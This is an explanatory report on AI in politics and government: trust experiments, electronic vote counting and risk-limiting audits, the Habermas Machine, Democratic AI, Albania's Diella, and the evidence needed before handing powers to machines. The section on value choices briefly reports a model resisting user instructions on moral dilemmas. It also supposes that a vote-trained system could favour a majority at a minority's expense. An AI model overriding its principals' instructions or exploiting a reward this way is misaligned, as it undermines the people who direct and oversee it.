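Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how descriptions of AI affect trust in the government that uses it. They recorded their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data, which prevented them from choosing whichever analysis gave the best result. The experiment had four steps:

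1. They recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom through an online panel and analysed the answers of 1,198.
2. Each person read three short descriptions, one about tax returns, one about welfare claims and one about bail, with the order chosen at random.
3. For each subject, chance determined which of five versions the person read. One had human officials doing the work. Another had AI doing it and listed the benefits. The other three listed the same benefits and added a paragraph about a risk.
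4. After each description, people rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control on scales from 1 to 7, and said whether the state should use more or less AI.

The risks were that the state could no longer manage without the AI, that people could hardly challenge its decisions, or that nobody knew how it reached them.

| Version | Trust in government | Sense of losing control |
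|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, but the state depends on it | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, but decisions are hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, but nobody knows how it decides | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Efficient AI raised trust by half a point, but it also made people feel less in control. Adding any of the risks lowered trust by about a point, so people who read about both the benefits and a risk trusted the government less than those who read about human officials. Between 66 and 71 per cent of them wanted the state to use less AI. The pattern was similar for all three subjects.

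The half-point gain in trust may be mostly a response to speed rather than to AI. In the version with human officials, a welfare claim took four to six weeks and officials sometimes overlooked documents. In the version with AI, simple claims often took less than a day. One of the two statements used to measure trust was that the government could be trusted to make "quick and good decisions". The experiment had no version in which human officials were as fast as the AI.

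The losses of trust are open to a similar doubt. No version described human officials whose decisions were hard to challenge, so the experiment can't separate objections to AI from objections to having no effective appeal. Some of the text was also loaded. The tax version about appeals called the system "an anonymous machine" and a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", and people then rated whether "anonymous forces" made decisions that affected their lives. The shared wording can't explain the whole loss of trust, because the other two risks had almost the same effect. But a neutral account of the same problems might have reduced trust less.

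The descriptions of AI that people could hardly challenge resembled real cases. In the bail version, courts presumed the AI was correct and defendants had to prove it wrong, much as the people accused through Horizon and Robodebt had to.

Wuttke and colleagues suggest that AI in government could fail because of its success. Early gains in efficiency would encourage wider use, and people would notice the loss of control only later. Their results fit that prediction but don't test it. The survey typically took six and a half minutes and compared people who had read different descriptions, so it could not show whether anyone's early approval later turned to regret.

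### Preferring a machine to a political opponent

*Ad Machina*, a preprint about an experiment in the summer of 2024, examined whether support for AI depends on who would otherwise make the decision. The decision was where the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, should set the base interest rate. Donald Trump, a Republican, had appointed the bank's chair, Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, had reappointed him. The researchers could therefore truthfully associate Powell with either party.

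*Ad Machina* surveyed about 2,500 Americans on whether AI should set the Federal Reserve's interest rate. People were more willing to hand over the decision when they read that a president from the other party had appointed Jerome Powell, the Fed chair, than when they read that a president from their own party had. The AI, the decision and the chair were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how people saw the chair.

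The preprint estimates that seeing Powell as a political opponent raised support for AI by over 45 per cent, but only among people whose view of his party changed because of what they had read. The average effect across the whole sample is smaller. In a hypothetical case, if the text changed the view of one person in ten and raised support across the sample by 4.5 points, the estimated effect among those whose view changed would be 4.5 divided by 0.1, or 45 points. The calculation assumes that the text influenced support only by changing Powell's perceived party. If the name of a disliked president made people angry about politics in general, the estimate would be too high.

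The finding concerns a change in support and does not mean that a majority preferred AI to the chair. It may also apply less well to other political decisions. The Federal Reserve has stated goals for prices and employment and already leaves the decision to specialists, whereas a dispute over abortion law has no agreed target for a machine to meet.

If partisanship does affect support in this way, elections would too. Support for the machine would rise among voters for the losing party and fall among voters for the winning party. A government that introduced such a system after a favourable poll could find a few years later that different people wanted to abolish it, even if the system's decisions had not become worse.

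### Working for an algorithm

Four in five Quinnipiac respondents said they would not take a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor. In a 2023 field experiment, researchers gave American workers a brief, similar experience and then measured its effect on their political opinions. More than 1,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, completed the experiment.

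1. The workers answered a survey that included questions on whether algorithms should replace people in public decisions, such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and placing street lights.
2. The researchers offered them further work. Sorting short texts paid $1, and rating comments paid $3 and supposedly suited people who could see the bigger picture. The two jobs were in fact identical.
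3. A few days later, each worker learned which job they had got. Some read that an algorithm had decided this, and others that a named member of staff had. In reality the assignment was random.
4. The comments they worked on were also random. Some workers read mostly favourable predictions about AI, some mostly unfavourable ones, and others read about fashion.
5. Four to seven days after the job, an apparently unrelated employer asked them about public decisions again.

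Having an algorithm as a boss had no detectable effect on workers' support for AI in public policy, whether or not it gave them the job they wanted. The workers had noticed the algorithm, however. About three-quarters of those it assigned correctly remembered that it had made the decision, and as a group they were less satisfied and put in less effort than workers with a human boss.

Reading favourable comments about AI moved support by 0.043 to 0.045 on the researchers' scale. The largest estimate for the algorithmic boss was 0.010, and its published test statistic implies a plausible range for the true effect from slightly below zero to about 0.025. The effect could therefore be a little over half as large as that of the favourable comments, but is unlikely to be larger.

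Workers updated their opinions even when the comments contradicted their earlier views. Those who read favourable comments were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to increase enforcement against illegal building, and those who read unfavourable comments were 8 points less likely. The comments had little effect on opinions about parole and other punishments, where people were most opposed to AI from the start.

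The experiment doesn't rule out that experience matters. The workers lost or gained only $2 on a task of about eight minutes, and they couldn't tell whether the algorithm had made a mistake. They may also have seen no connection between a hiring program and parole. Someone who loses her housing benefit because of a faulty program would have a much stronger reason to reconsider what programs should decide. The experiment also took place before AI was widely familiar to the public. Only 15 per cent of the workers knew of ChatGPT, which had come out a few months earlier.

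### Whether people want AI or fewer politicians

A person asked whether AI should replace politicians is comparing the two, so her answer can change when her opinion of either changes. If she rates her member of parliament at 5 out of 10 and AI at 3, she will oppose the replacement. She will support it if a scandal lowers her rating of the politician to 2, even though her opinion of AI hasn't improved.

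*Ad Machina* provides the best evidence that this happens, because the researchers changed only the human side of the comparison. The British and Japanese surveys cast some doubt on whether distrust of politicians is the main reason people want AI to decide, because people who distrusted the government were not more favourable to it. Pickering and colleagues found no significant relationship in Britain. In Japan, the people who trusted the government most were slightly more favourable than those who trusted it least, scoring about 0.3 points higher on the five-point scale, other things being equal.

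The findings are compatible if distrust has two opposite effects. A citizen who distrusts her government may want to take decisions away from it, but she may also distrust any machine that it would buy, instruct and maintain. *Ad Machina* asked about one official at an existing institution, where the wish to remove an opponent could be the stronger effect. In a general question about AI in politics, the two effects may largely cancel out. König found that people with a populist view of democracy opposed AI in political decisions, but this doesn't settle the matter, because he deliberately measured that view separately from discontent with politicians.

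Pollsters could distinguish between the explanations by asking people to rate politicians and AI separately, and by offering other replacements for politicians, such as a panel of experts or citizens chosen by lot. If someone would accept any replacement offered, their support for AI is weak evidence that they trust machines.

### Judging a system nobody has lived under

Respondents who imagine a governing machine have to supply most of the details themselves. Of two people who favour giving seats to an algorithm, one may picture a program that votes as most citizens would wish, and the other a program that ignores public opinion and pursues economic growth. Both count as supporters of "an algorithm", though each might oppose the program the other imagined.

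Few of the survey questions include an error rate, and none of those about government could include one based on experience, so nobody can tell whether respondents' trust matches the machines' reliability. Researchers can at least compare polls about driverless cars with crash records.

Opinions formed from so little information also change easily. In the British experiment, one added paragraph moved trust by about a point on a seven-point scale. A government could probably get a favourable poll by describing the speed of its system and leaving out the appeals procedure. A poll that included the appeals procedure might get a different result. Both descriptions might be accurate, so anyone choosing between the results would have to decide what voters should know before they answer.

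Surveys are perhaps least informative about how people would behave when a decision went against them. Many voters accept an election defeat partly because they can campaign again and win the next one. A respondent who approves of a machine in general hasn't yet seen it decide to close her local hospital, and she may not know whether she would accept the decision, appeal or refuse to comply. Her prediction could be wrong in either direction. People who say they distrust AI still use it, and many people who trusted a benefits office to calculate correctly changed their minds when it wrongly told them they owed money.

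## Machines tried in political work

Poll respondents had to imagine a machine in government, but researchers and governments have already given machines smaller political jobs. The table orders four of these trials, none of which tested a machine that governs, by how much the machine decided or was meant to decide.

| Trial | The machine's job | What people decided | What the trial tested |
|---|---|---|---|
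| Electronic vote counting | Recording votes and adding them up | Whom to vote for | Accuracy |
| Habermas Machine | Drafting statements of a group's shared view | Whether to endorse them | Acceptance |
| Democratic AI | Designing a rule for sharing money in a game | Which rule to play under | Acceptance |
| Diella | Helping citizens obtain documents, with a promise that it would award public contracts | The contracts, as far as outsiders can tell | Neither |

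### The 4,096 surplus votes in Schaerbeek

Counting votes is the political job that machines have done longest. Belgium began experimenting with electronic voting in 1991, and by 1999 the system covered 44 per cent of the population. A voter made her choice on a screen, and the machine wrote it on a magnetic card. She put the card into an electronic ballot box connected to a computer, which kept a copy of each vote in memory and added up the votes when the polling station closed.

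On the night of the federal election of 18 May 2003, the totals for Schaerbeek, in Brussels, showed one candidate with more preference votes than his whole party list had votes, which was impossible. According to the official experts' report (Belgian Chamber of Representatives, 2003), investigators traced the error to a single polling station and recounted the cards from its ballot box. The new count gave the candidate 4,096 fewer votes.

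Computers store a number as a row of binary digits, or bits, each worth twice as much as the one before: 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the thirteenth bit changes from 0 to 1 by accident, the count rises by 4,096. The experts found nothing in the program's code that could have added the votes, and they could not reproduce the error on the same computer. They concluded that a bit had very probably flipped spontaneously. The error of 4,096 votes is good evidence for this, since only 13 of the whole numbers up to 5,000 are powers of two. Nobody established what flipped the bit, though journalists have often blamed a cosmic ray, which can flip bits.

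Officials noticed the error because it was large. If the fifth bit had flipped instead, the candidate would have gained 16 votes and the total would probably have looked normal. The program did not count the votes twice or cross-check its totals. The experts considered the incident very probably isolated, but this is hard to confirm because a check that catches only impossible totals can't reveal small errors elsewhere.

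Eleven years later, Belgium had an error that certification and testing had missed. According to the interior ministry (SPF Intérieur, 2014), the official experts received certified software in April 2014 and found no problem in their usual tests in May. On election night, the program that combined the results detected inconsistent preference votes and rejected the disks from some polling stations. This was better than a wrong total, because officials knew that something had failed.

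### Results that do not depend on the software

Two American computer scientists, Ronald Rivest and John Wack, proposed a principle for avoiding this dependence on the program. In *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (2006), they call a voting system software-independent if an unnoticed fault in its software can't change the result without leaving evidence that somebody could find. The software may still contain errors, but people can discover a wrong result without having to trust the program that produced it.

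They doubted that testing could replace such evidence. In one American election, officials expected a machine to hold 10,000 votes, but it had room for only about 3,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and officials had to rerun part of the election. Test voters would have noticed the problem only if they had cast thousands of votes. Even when a test reveals a fault, it can't show whether that fault changed the result of the real election.

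Rivest and Wack also distinguish between detecting a wrong result and correcting it. If the law treats the paper ballots as the official votes, officials can count them and declare the right winner. If the paper can only show that something went wrong, they may have to hold the election again.

The recount in Schaerbeek corrected the total, but Belgian voters still had to rely on the software because they could not read a magnetic card without a machine. If the program had shown one choice on the screen and written another on the card, every recount would have repeated the error. Voters can check a paper ballot themselves, but this catches errors only if they do it, and blind voters may need software to read the ballot to them.

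Belgium tried adding paper in the same election. In Waarschoot and Verlaine, a printer produced a ticket for each vote. The experts confirmed that the tickets matched the choices on the screen, but they judged the results of the later hand count unreliable. They blamed the tickets' design, which had made it impossible to count them as the law required. Rivest and Wack warn that a system becomes dependent on its software again if people can't use the paper easily. A Belgian law of 2014 provides for electronic voting with paper proof. *Élections de 2024* (2024), by the Collège d'experts appointed under that law, still deals with practical errors and proposes measures to stop voters receiving the wrong smart card.

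### How a risk-limiting audit works

Paper ballots are useful only if somebody looks at them. A risk-limiting audit is a method for deciding how many to look at. The simplest kind, for an election with two candidates, has five steps:

1. Officials store the paper ballots and list how many each container holds, so that every ballot has a number.
2. They set a risk limit, which is the largest chance they will accept that the audit leaves a wrong winner in place. A common choice is 5 per cent.
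3. They draw numbers at random, find those ballots and read them by eye.
4. They keep a running score that starts at 1. For each ballot for the reported winner, they multiply the score by the winner's reported share divided by 0.5. For each ballot for the loser, they multiply it by the loser's reported share divided by 0.5.
5. They stop once the score exceeds 1 divided by the risk limit, which is 20 for a limit of 5 per cent. If the score stays below that, they go on drawing and finally count every ballot by hand. The hand count then replaces the machine's result.

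*RAIRE* (2019), a paper on auditing more complicated elections, sets out this stopping rule.

Suppose the machine count has Anna beating Ben by 60 per cent to 40. Each ballot for Anna multiplies the score by 1.2 and each ballot for Ben multiplies it by 0.8. If the first 150 ballots include 90 for Anna and 60 for Ben, the score is 1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰, or about 20.5, and the audit can stop. If they include 80 for Anna and 70 for Ben, the score is about 0.36. Anna still leads in the sample, but her lead is weak evidence that she won, so the officials have to draw more ballots.

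The rule works because the score tends to grow only if Anna really won. If the election was a tie, a random ballot is equally likely to multiply the score by 1.2 or by 0.8, which average 1. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with £1 and has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. If Ben really won, the score tends to fall and the chance is even smaller.

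The number of ballots an audit has to check depends mainly on the margin and hardly at all on the size of the electorate. *Risk Limiting Audits*, a proposal by the campaign group Wisconsin Election Integrity, describes numbering about 2.7 million ballots across the state. The winner of Wisconsin's 2018 Senate election received 55.4 per cent of the vote and the loser 44.5 per cent. At a risk limit of 5 per cent, an audit would have had to check about 510 ballots on average. If the result had been 51 to 49, it would have had to check about 15,000.

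Auditors need to check fewer ballots if they can compare the machine's record of each one with the paper. Stark (2023) calculates that checking about 70 ballots would be enough to confirm a presidential result in California at a 5 per cent risk limit if the reported results were accurate. Comparing whole batches would require checking about 26,700 ballots. In 2022, auditors in Georgia tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards, while Stark's method would have required about 1,300. Stark's figures are projections, not results from completed audits, but they suggest that cost is a weak reason for not checking.

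*Auditing Elections* explains that a risk limit of 5 per cent means that if the announced winner is wrong, the audit has at least a 95 per cent chance of leading to a full hand count. It does not mean that the winner has a 5 per cent chance of being the wrong one. The audit also confirms the winner rather than the exact totals, so 16 surplus votes for a candidate who won easily could remain undiscovered. Even a perfect audit will confirm the wrong result if somebody has replaced the paper ballots. IFES's *Risk-Limiting Audits* (2021), a guide for election officials, lists a trustworthy audit trail among the prerequisites.

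Software is hard to prove ultra-reliable, but election officials with a good paper record do not need to prove that a program will count correctly in every future election. They can check the result of the current one against the marked ballots, a ground truth that does not come from the counting program. Most other political work has no comparable ground truth.

### The Habermas Machine

When a group of people disagree about lowering the voting age, nobody can look up the correct statement of what they have in common. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, reported in *Science* that they had trained a system to write such statements. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who saw communication as the way to mutual understanding. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic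 Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts a number of candidate statements for the whole group, for example 32.
3. Another model predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and works out which statements would win.
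5. The members rank the best candidates and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses these to draft revised statements, and the members rank those too.

One question took about 15 minutes. The simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to the system's success, according to tests in which the researchers removed parts of the system.

Rankings can find a compromise, as an invented example shows. Suppose five people rank three statements about voting at 16: A favours it, B favours it for local elections only, and C opposes it. Two people prefer A, then B, then C; two prefer C, then B, then A; and the fifth prefers B, then A, then C. Only one person puts B first, but B wins because three of the five prefer it to A and three prefer it to C. If the fifth person had shared the first pair's ranking, A would have beaten both other statements by three votes to two, and the minority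 would have got the statement they liked least.

Whether the machine finds a compromise depends partly on the rule the designers choose for combining the rankings. Tessler and colleagues see this as an advantage, since anyone can inspect the rule and change it, for instance to give minorities more weight. Rankings also make exaggeration less useful, because someone who would score a statement at minus 1,000 can only rank it last.

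*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that the study had 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom and used the language model Chinchilla. DeepMind introduced Chinchilla in 2022, so a current model might well write better statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's in about 56 per cent of comparisons, and rated the machine's statements clearer, more informative and fairer. The machine produced its statements in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes. The groups were less divided after the discussion.

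People preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, which is a modest lead. The mediators were lay people recruited for the study, so the result doesn't show that the machine would do better than a professional. The machine's advantage in speed is much larger, and it matters more if the aim is to let thousands of groups deliberate at once.

The researchers came closest to measuring accuracy when they compared each statement with the opinions behind it. The initial statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave the minority more weight than that. This may be desirable, because people in the minority have the most reason to criticise a draft, but a group that wanted a faithful summary of its views would count it as an error.

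The team that built the system repeated the experiment with a sample that matched the British population and obtained similar results. This was a useful check, but not an independent one. No public body had to act on the statements, so participants could endorse a compromise without living with its consequences. A statement that everyone in the group endorses may also be factually wrong.

Critics have since questioned whether agreement is the right target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises three objections from 2025. Volpe argues that building a system to maximise consensus rests on a misreading of Habermas, who did not say that people should deliberate to reach a consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that the training data, the target and the method of combining opinions all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández add that treating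 political conflict as a technical problem weakens politics and the organisations that link citizens to government.

Volpe's objection seems the most damaging to the system's use in politics. If a union and an employer agree on a statement that they both value good working conditions, the machine has found common ground without resolving their dispute about pay. A clear account of their disagreement might have helped them more. Palomo Hernández's point is also correct, but a human mediator has a view of deliberation too, and that view is often harder to inspect than a voting rule.

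People may also like what the machine writes but not want to take part. In 2025 Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch, two of the researchers behind the British experiment on tax, welfare and bail, published a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. Those who read that AI would help to run a deliberation were less willing to join it, and expected it to be of lower quality, than those who read that humans would do the same tasks. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* notes that the experiment did not include any output from an AI system. Its result is compatible with the one from Britain, where people judged statements rather than a description. A city that introduced such a system might get good statements from a group of residents who were unusually willing to take part.

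### A redistribution rule designed by a machine

The Habermas Machine put people's opinions into words. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues, also mostly at DeepMind, had a machine design a rule for how much money people received.

Four players took part in an online investment game. At the start of each round, one received 10 coins and the other three each received the same smaller amount, except in equal groups, where all four received 10. Each player chose how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule determined how to divide it among the players.

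Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the three poor players have 2 coins each and contribute both. The fund receives 11 coins and grows to 17.6. The table shows what each player would have at the end of the round under three rules people might propose.

| Rule for sharing the fund | Rich player | Each poor player |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to the coins contributed | 13.0 | 3.2 |
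| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 7.5 | 5.0 |

Equal shares give a player little reason to contribute, because the player gets back only 0.4 of a coin (1.6 divided by 4) for each one contributed. Sharing in proportion to the coins contributed removes that problem but preserves the initial inequality.

Koster and colleagues used the machine to look for a more popular rule:

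1. They recorded how people played and voted under existing rules.
2. They trained simulated players to behave in the same way.
3. They had a learning system try out rules on the simulated players and keep the changes that won more votes.
4. New human players played ten rounds under the machine's rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which they would rather use in a further game.

The machine's rule won a majority against each of the three rules in the table. It also beat rules applied by human referees whom the researchers had paid to win votes. It reduced inequality by taking account of how much players started with, but punished those who relied on other people's contributions, returning very little to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins.

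The votes show that players accepted the rule, but not that it was fair. In the example, if everyone votes for the rule that pays them most, sharing by the fraction contributed beats either alternative by three votes to one because three of the four players are poor. With three rich players and one poor one, a system trained to win votes might learn to favour the rich. Koster and colleagues acknowledged the danger that a majority could exploit a minority, and did not present their work as a case for government by AI.

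The game is also far simpler than a tax system. Players could see what everyone else had, the game did not include illness or children, and no one could lobby for a different rule or move away. The sums at stake were small. The simulated players in step 3 were a reasonable model of people only because the researchers had recorded so many people playing the same game, and no finance ministry has thousands of recorded trials of a tax reform it is planning.

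Koster and colleagues reported a related experiment in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). This time the machine handed out resources from a shared pool, and players chose how much to give back. Its policy produced a larger and more equal surplus than the alternatives. The machine was more generous when the pool was full and temporarily gave less to players who had kept too much. The researchers then studied its behaviour and wrote a similar rule that people could understand, and players preferred that version.

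The result suggests a limited role for machines in designing policy. A machine can search many possible rules, and people can then restate a promising one in terms that voters can discuss, amend and repeal. The machine would not have to stay in charge afterwards. The simpler rule was also more popular, which is evidence, though from one game, that acceptance depends on more than performance.

### Diella's promise and its actual work

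Albania's government promised much more. Public contracts have long caused corruption scandals there, and the European Union, which Albania hopes to join by 2030, has demanded action. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system with the image of a woman in traditional dress, as his minister for public procurement. He said it would manage and award all public tenders and make them "100%" free of corruption, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. The government gave no details of how people would supervise it.

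El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* reports that Rama also described a smaller role for Diella, saying the government was handing over only the fast processing of data, not final decisions. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* likewise notes that the government did not intend to leave procurement to Diella alone. This is inconsistent with Diella awarding every contract, which would make it a decision-maker whose mistakes somebody has to answer for. If it only sorts documents for officials, it is office software, whatever its title. Members of the opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made an error or helped a fraud, and suggested the programmer.

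Diella started in 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the Albanian government's website for public services, where it helped people and businesses obtain official documents. By November 2026 it had handled 3 million interactions and issued 160,000 documents, according to government figures in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Even if the figures are right, they measure use rather than accuracy or trust.

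There is much less evidence that Diella has worked on tenders. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found its role in them unclear a year after the appointment. An undated government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, gives autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into public procurement. The economy minister is unlikely to have announced that target if an AI system had already been awarding the contracts.

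### Charges against the heads of the agency

The National Agency for Information Society, which runs the state's digital systems, built Diella. Within a few months of Diella's appointment, Albania's special prosecutors for corruption and organised crime had put the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest. El País reports that they were also pursuing six other people, including a senior police officer and three businessmen. The allegations, which have not been proven in court, range from rigging tenders to kidnapping and intimidating a technology entrepreneur to make him withdraw from one.

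ABC Color found no sign that anyone had misused Diella itself, so the case is not evidence that the software failed or that its designers built it to favour particular firms. It does show why reliable, unbiased software may not be enough. Diella's lack of relatives or friends to reward was presented as an advantage in a speech to parliament through its avatar, but people who have such ties still write the rules, enter the data and control access to the computers.

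The allegation about the entrepreneur also illustrates a limit of any program that compares bids. Suppose three firms could build a system for €9 million, €10 million and €12 million, and somebody threatens the two cheaper firms until they withdraw. A program that receives only the remaining bid will correctly find it the cheapest, and the state will pay €3 million too much. Corrupt officials can also write the requirements to suit one company, or approve expensive changes after the contract is signed. Even a program that ranks bids perfectly would not detect any of this without other information.

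Andi Hoxhaj, a specialist in the region's law at King's College London, told El País that it was too early to assess Diella properly, and that the right test was whether it helped to detect irregularities and establish whether firms were eligible to bid. That is a more useful standard than "100%" free of corruption, which no record could prove. If investigators examined 300 tenders and found every one clean, the rule of three would support only a claim that fewer than about 1 per cent were corrupt. Even that claim would assume that the investigators could recognise corruption, which the people involved take care to hide.

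Diella has therefore not been a test of either accuracy or acceptance. Nobody has published a comparison of its decisions on tenders with those of officials, and it is not clear that it has made any such decisions. Albanians have criticised and mocked it, and opponents of the government have protested in the streets, but mainly over corruption among politicians, so the protesters may have no strong opinion about the software.

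### The plan for manually auditable procurement

In November 2026 the government announced another attempt. It planned to centralise procurement in a single public body that would buy on behalf of state institutions, with AI analysing risks and preparing documents. According to Albeu, an Albanian news site, Diella would manage a virtual file on every business, so firms would no longer have to collect paperwork for each bid. Rama said that the model would cut costs and bureaucracy and that next year's budget would include it.

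Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, which will work alongside Diella on particular kinds of procurement. He said the two would give much greater control over the process. But if both use the same virtual files, a false entry about a company's taxes could cause errors in both.

The most important change is Rama's statement that the process will be "manually auditable". According to Albeu, anyone with concerns will be able to follow a tender and check it by hand, and losing bidders will be able to examine every page. Rama contrasted this with the original idea, saying people had feared that the process would stay closed inside Diella. If the government keeps the promise, firms will have some ability to contest decisions, which the claimants in the Robodebt and Dutch cases mostly lacked.

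Officials auditing an election choose the ballots at random, whereas under the plan losing bidders would check only the tenders they lost. A firm has no reason to examine a contract it won improperly, and one that somebody has frightened away will probably not ask for the file. An independent auditor would therefore have to draw tenders at random, including those with a single bidder, and have people evaluate the bids again without seeing the program's ranking. The plan would also need a rule, fixed in advance, for how many disagreements should lead to a wider review. Some disagreement would be normal because bids, unlike ballots, can involve judgements of quality on which honest evaluators differ.

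The auditor would also need an independent record. Voters mark paper ballots themselves, but in the Albanian plan the information about each firm would be kept in a file managed through the system under audit. If someone altered that file, a losing bidder might check every page and find no error. To guard against this, firms could deposit a sealed copy of each bid with a court or another body that doesn't help run the software.

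## What evidence would show that a machine-based political system is adequate

An auditor can re-evaluate tenders by hand to measure how often a program and a person disagree. How much disagreement a government should accept depends on how well people would have done the same work.

A machine-based political system is adequate for a particular power if it uses that power at least as well as the people or institution that would otherwise hold it, and if the people it governs can still authorise it, contest its decisions and take the power back. Philosophers disagree about whether people would need that control if the machine governed better than they did. The definition covers one power at a time because a program that decides housing claims well may set interest rates badly.

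Comparing error rates alone can mislead. Robodebt made about 50 times as many reviews possible, so even at the same error rate as officials, it could have produced about 50 times as many false debts.

Often nobody knows the human error rate either. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many AI systems replace human procedures that nobody formally validated. A government would have to measure its officials' errors before it could judge the machine's. It should also compare a well-funded program with what officials could achieve for the same money, rather than with an office that has lost half its staff.

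### Decisions with and without a right answer

Some political decisions apply a rule, such as the decision whether a claimant who shares a flat with her sister qualifies for the single person's rate. The law determines the correct answer, and experienced adjudicators can usually establish it, though they will disagree about hard cases.

Other decisions depend on a prediction, such as how many school places a district will need in five years. The outcome later shows whether the prediction was right, but sometimes for only some of the cases. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, the judge never learns whether the defendant would have returned to court if released.

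Choices between values have no ground truth. A government deciding whether to build a hospital or cut taxes can check forecasts of lives saved and money spent against what happens, but no outcome can show how much tax it should have been willing to collect to save a life.

A language model's answer to a moral dilemma may depend on who made the model. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) reports a test of four models on three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. When the sacrifice meant pulling a lever to redirect a trolley, all four models chose it more often than human participants did. When it meant pushing someone off a bridge or giving up a patient who would otherwise survive, Claude seldom chose it, while the other three often did. When told which moral principle to follow, Gemini adjusted its answers considerably, Mistral somewhat and Llama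 hardly at all, while Claude largely resisted instructions to maximise the number of lives saved. If a ministry let a model settle such questions, its policy would depend partly on which company it had bought the model from.

Collecting more data about what citizens want doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to decide which preferences count before a program can add them up. In *The Perfect Politician*, the philosopher Lechterman considers a proposal to supplement or replace votes with records of people's purchases, searches and travel. He objects that such records may reveal people's vices rather than what they value, and that some preferences, such as a wish to dominate others, arguably shouldn't count.

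Using predictions also involves value choices. Suppose a fraud program can flag 100 people, of whom 20 are innocent, or use a stricter threshold and flag 40, of whom 2 are innocent. The stricter threshold spares 18 innocent people but misses 42 guilty people whom the looser one would catch. Accuracy tests can provide these numbers, but people have to choose the threshold.

### How many cases a comparison needs

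Suppose a program errs in 2 per cent of benefit appeals and officials err in 4 per cent. A government wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and a test that would report a difference only one time in 20 if none existed. It can calculate the number of appeals as follows:

1. For each group, multiply the share of wrong decisions by the share of right ones. This gives 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 for the program and 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384 for the officials, or 0.058 together.
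2. Divide by the square of the difference in error rates, 0.02² = 0.0004. The result is 145.
3. Multiply by 7.85, the standard factor for the two chances the government has chosen. The result is about 1,140 appeals in each group.

An office that decides 10,000 appeals a year would have enough appeals for the test in about 12 weeks. But a test of that size could show only that the program is better on average. To show the same advantage for a group that makes up 5 per cent of claimants, such as people with irregular earnings, the office would need 1,140 appeals from that group on each side of the test, which means 22,800 appeals in total on each side. Rarer errors also take longer to compare. If wrongful evictions followed 0.1 per cent of the program's decisions and 0.2 per cent of the officials', the test would need about 23,500 cases on each side.

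The people who establish the right answers make mistakes too. If a review panel is wrong in 3 per cent of appeals, independently of the program and the officials, the measured error rates become about 4.9 and 6.8 per cent. This makes the difference harder to detect, so the test needs about 2,430 appeals in each group instead of 1,140.

For a catastrophe, such as a civil war or the end of free elections, the requirement becomes impractical. To show that a governing system fails catastrophically less than once in 100 years, a government would need about 300 country-years without a failure, by the rule of three (3 divided by 0.01). A trial in a single country would therefore take about 300 years.

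Thirty countries could complete the trial in ten years if they ran unrelated systems. If they all bought the same program, one fault could affect them all, and thirty records might provide little more evidence than one. At 95 per cent confidence, a single country with ten years free of failures could rule out only a failure rate higher than about one in four years.

Hardly any human constitution has lasted 300 years, as supporters of machine government could fairly object. But historians have thousands of country-years of human government to study, including many collapses, and know a good deal about why they happened. A new kind of government would start without that knowledge.

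### Which powers to test first

It makes sense to start with frequent decisions that officials can reverse and that have a right answer somebody can establish soon, such as benefit appeals and building permits. Forecasts that can be checked within a year or two could follow, with officials still deciding how to act on them.

When a choice is between values, a machine can list options and estimate their effects. A government can test the estimates, but no trial, however long, could show that the machine's choice was correct.

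Powers over war, emergency rule, elections and the machine's own mandate should be handed over last, if at all. One failure could be irreversible, and nobody can collect the 300 country-years of evidence beforehand. Success with smaller powers would not replace that evidence, because even a million correct benefit decisions would not test how the machine handles an invasion.

### Claim, argument and evidence

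Industries in which failures can kill people often organise their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use and environment. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

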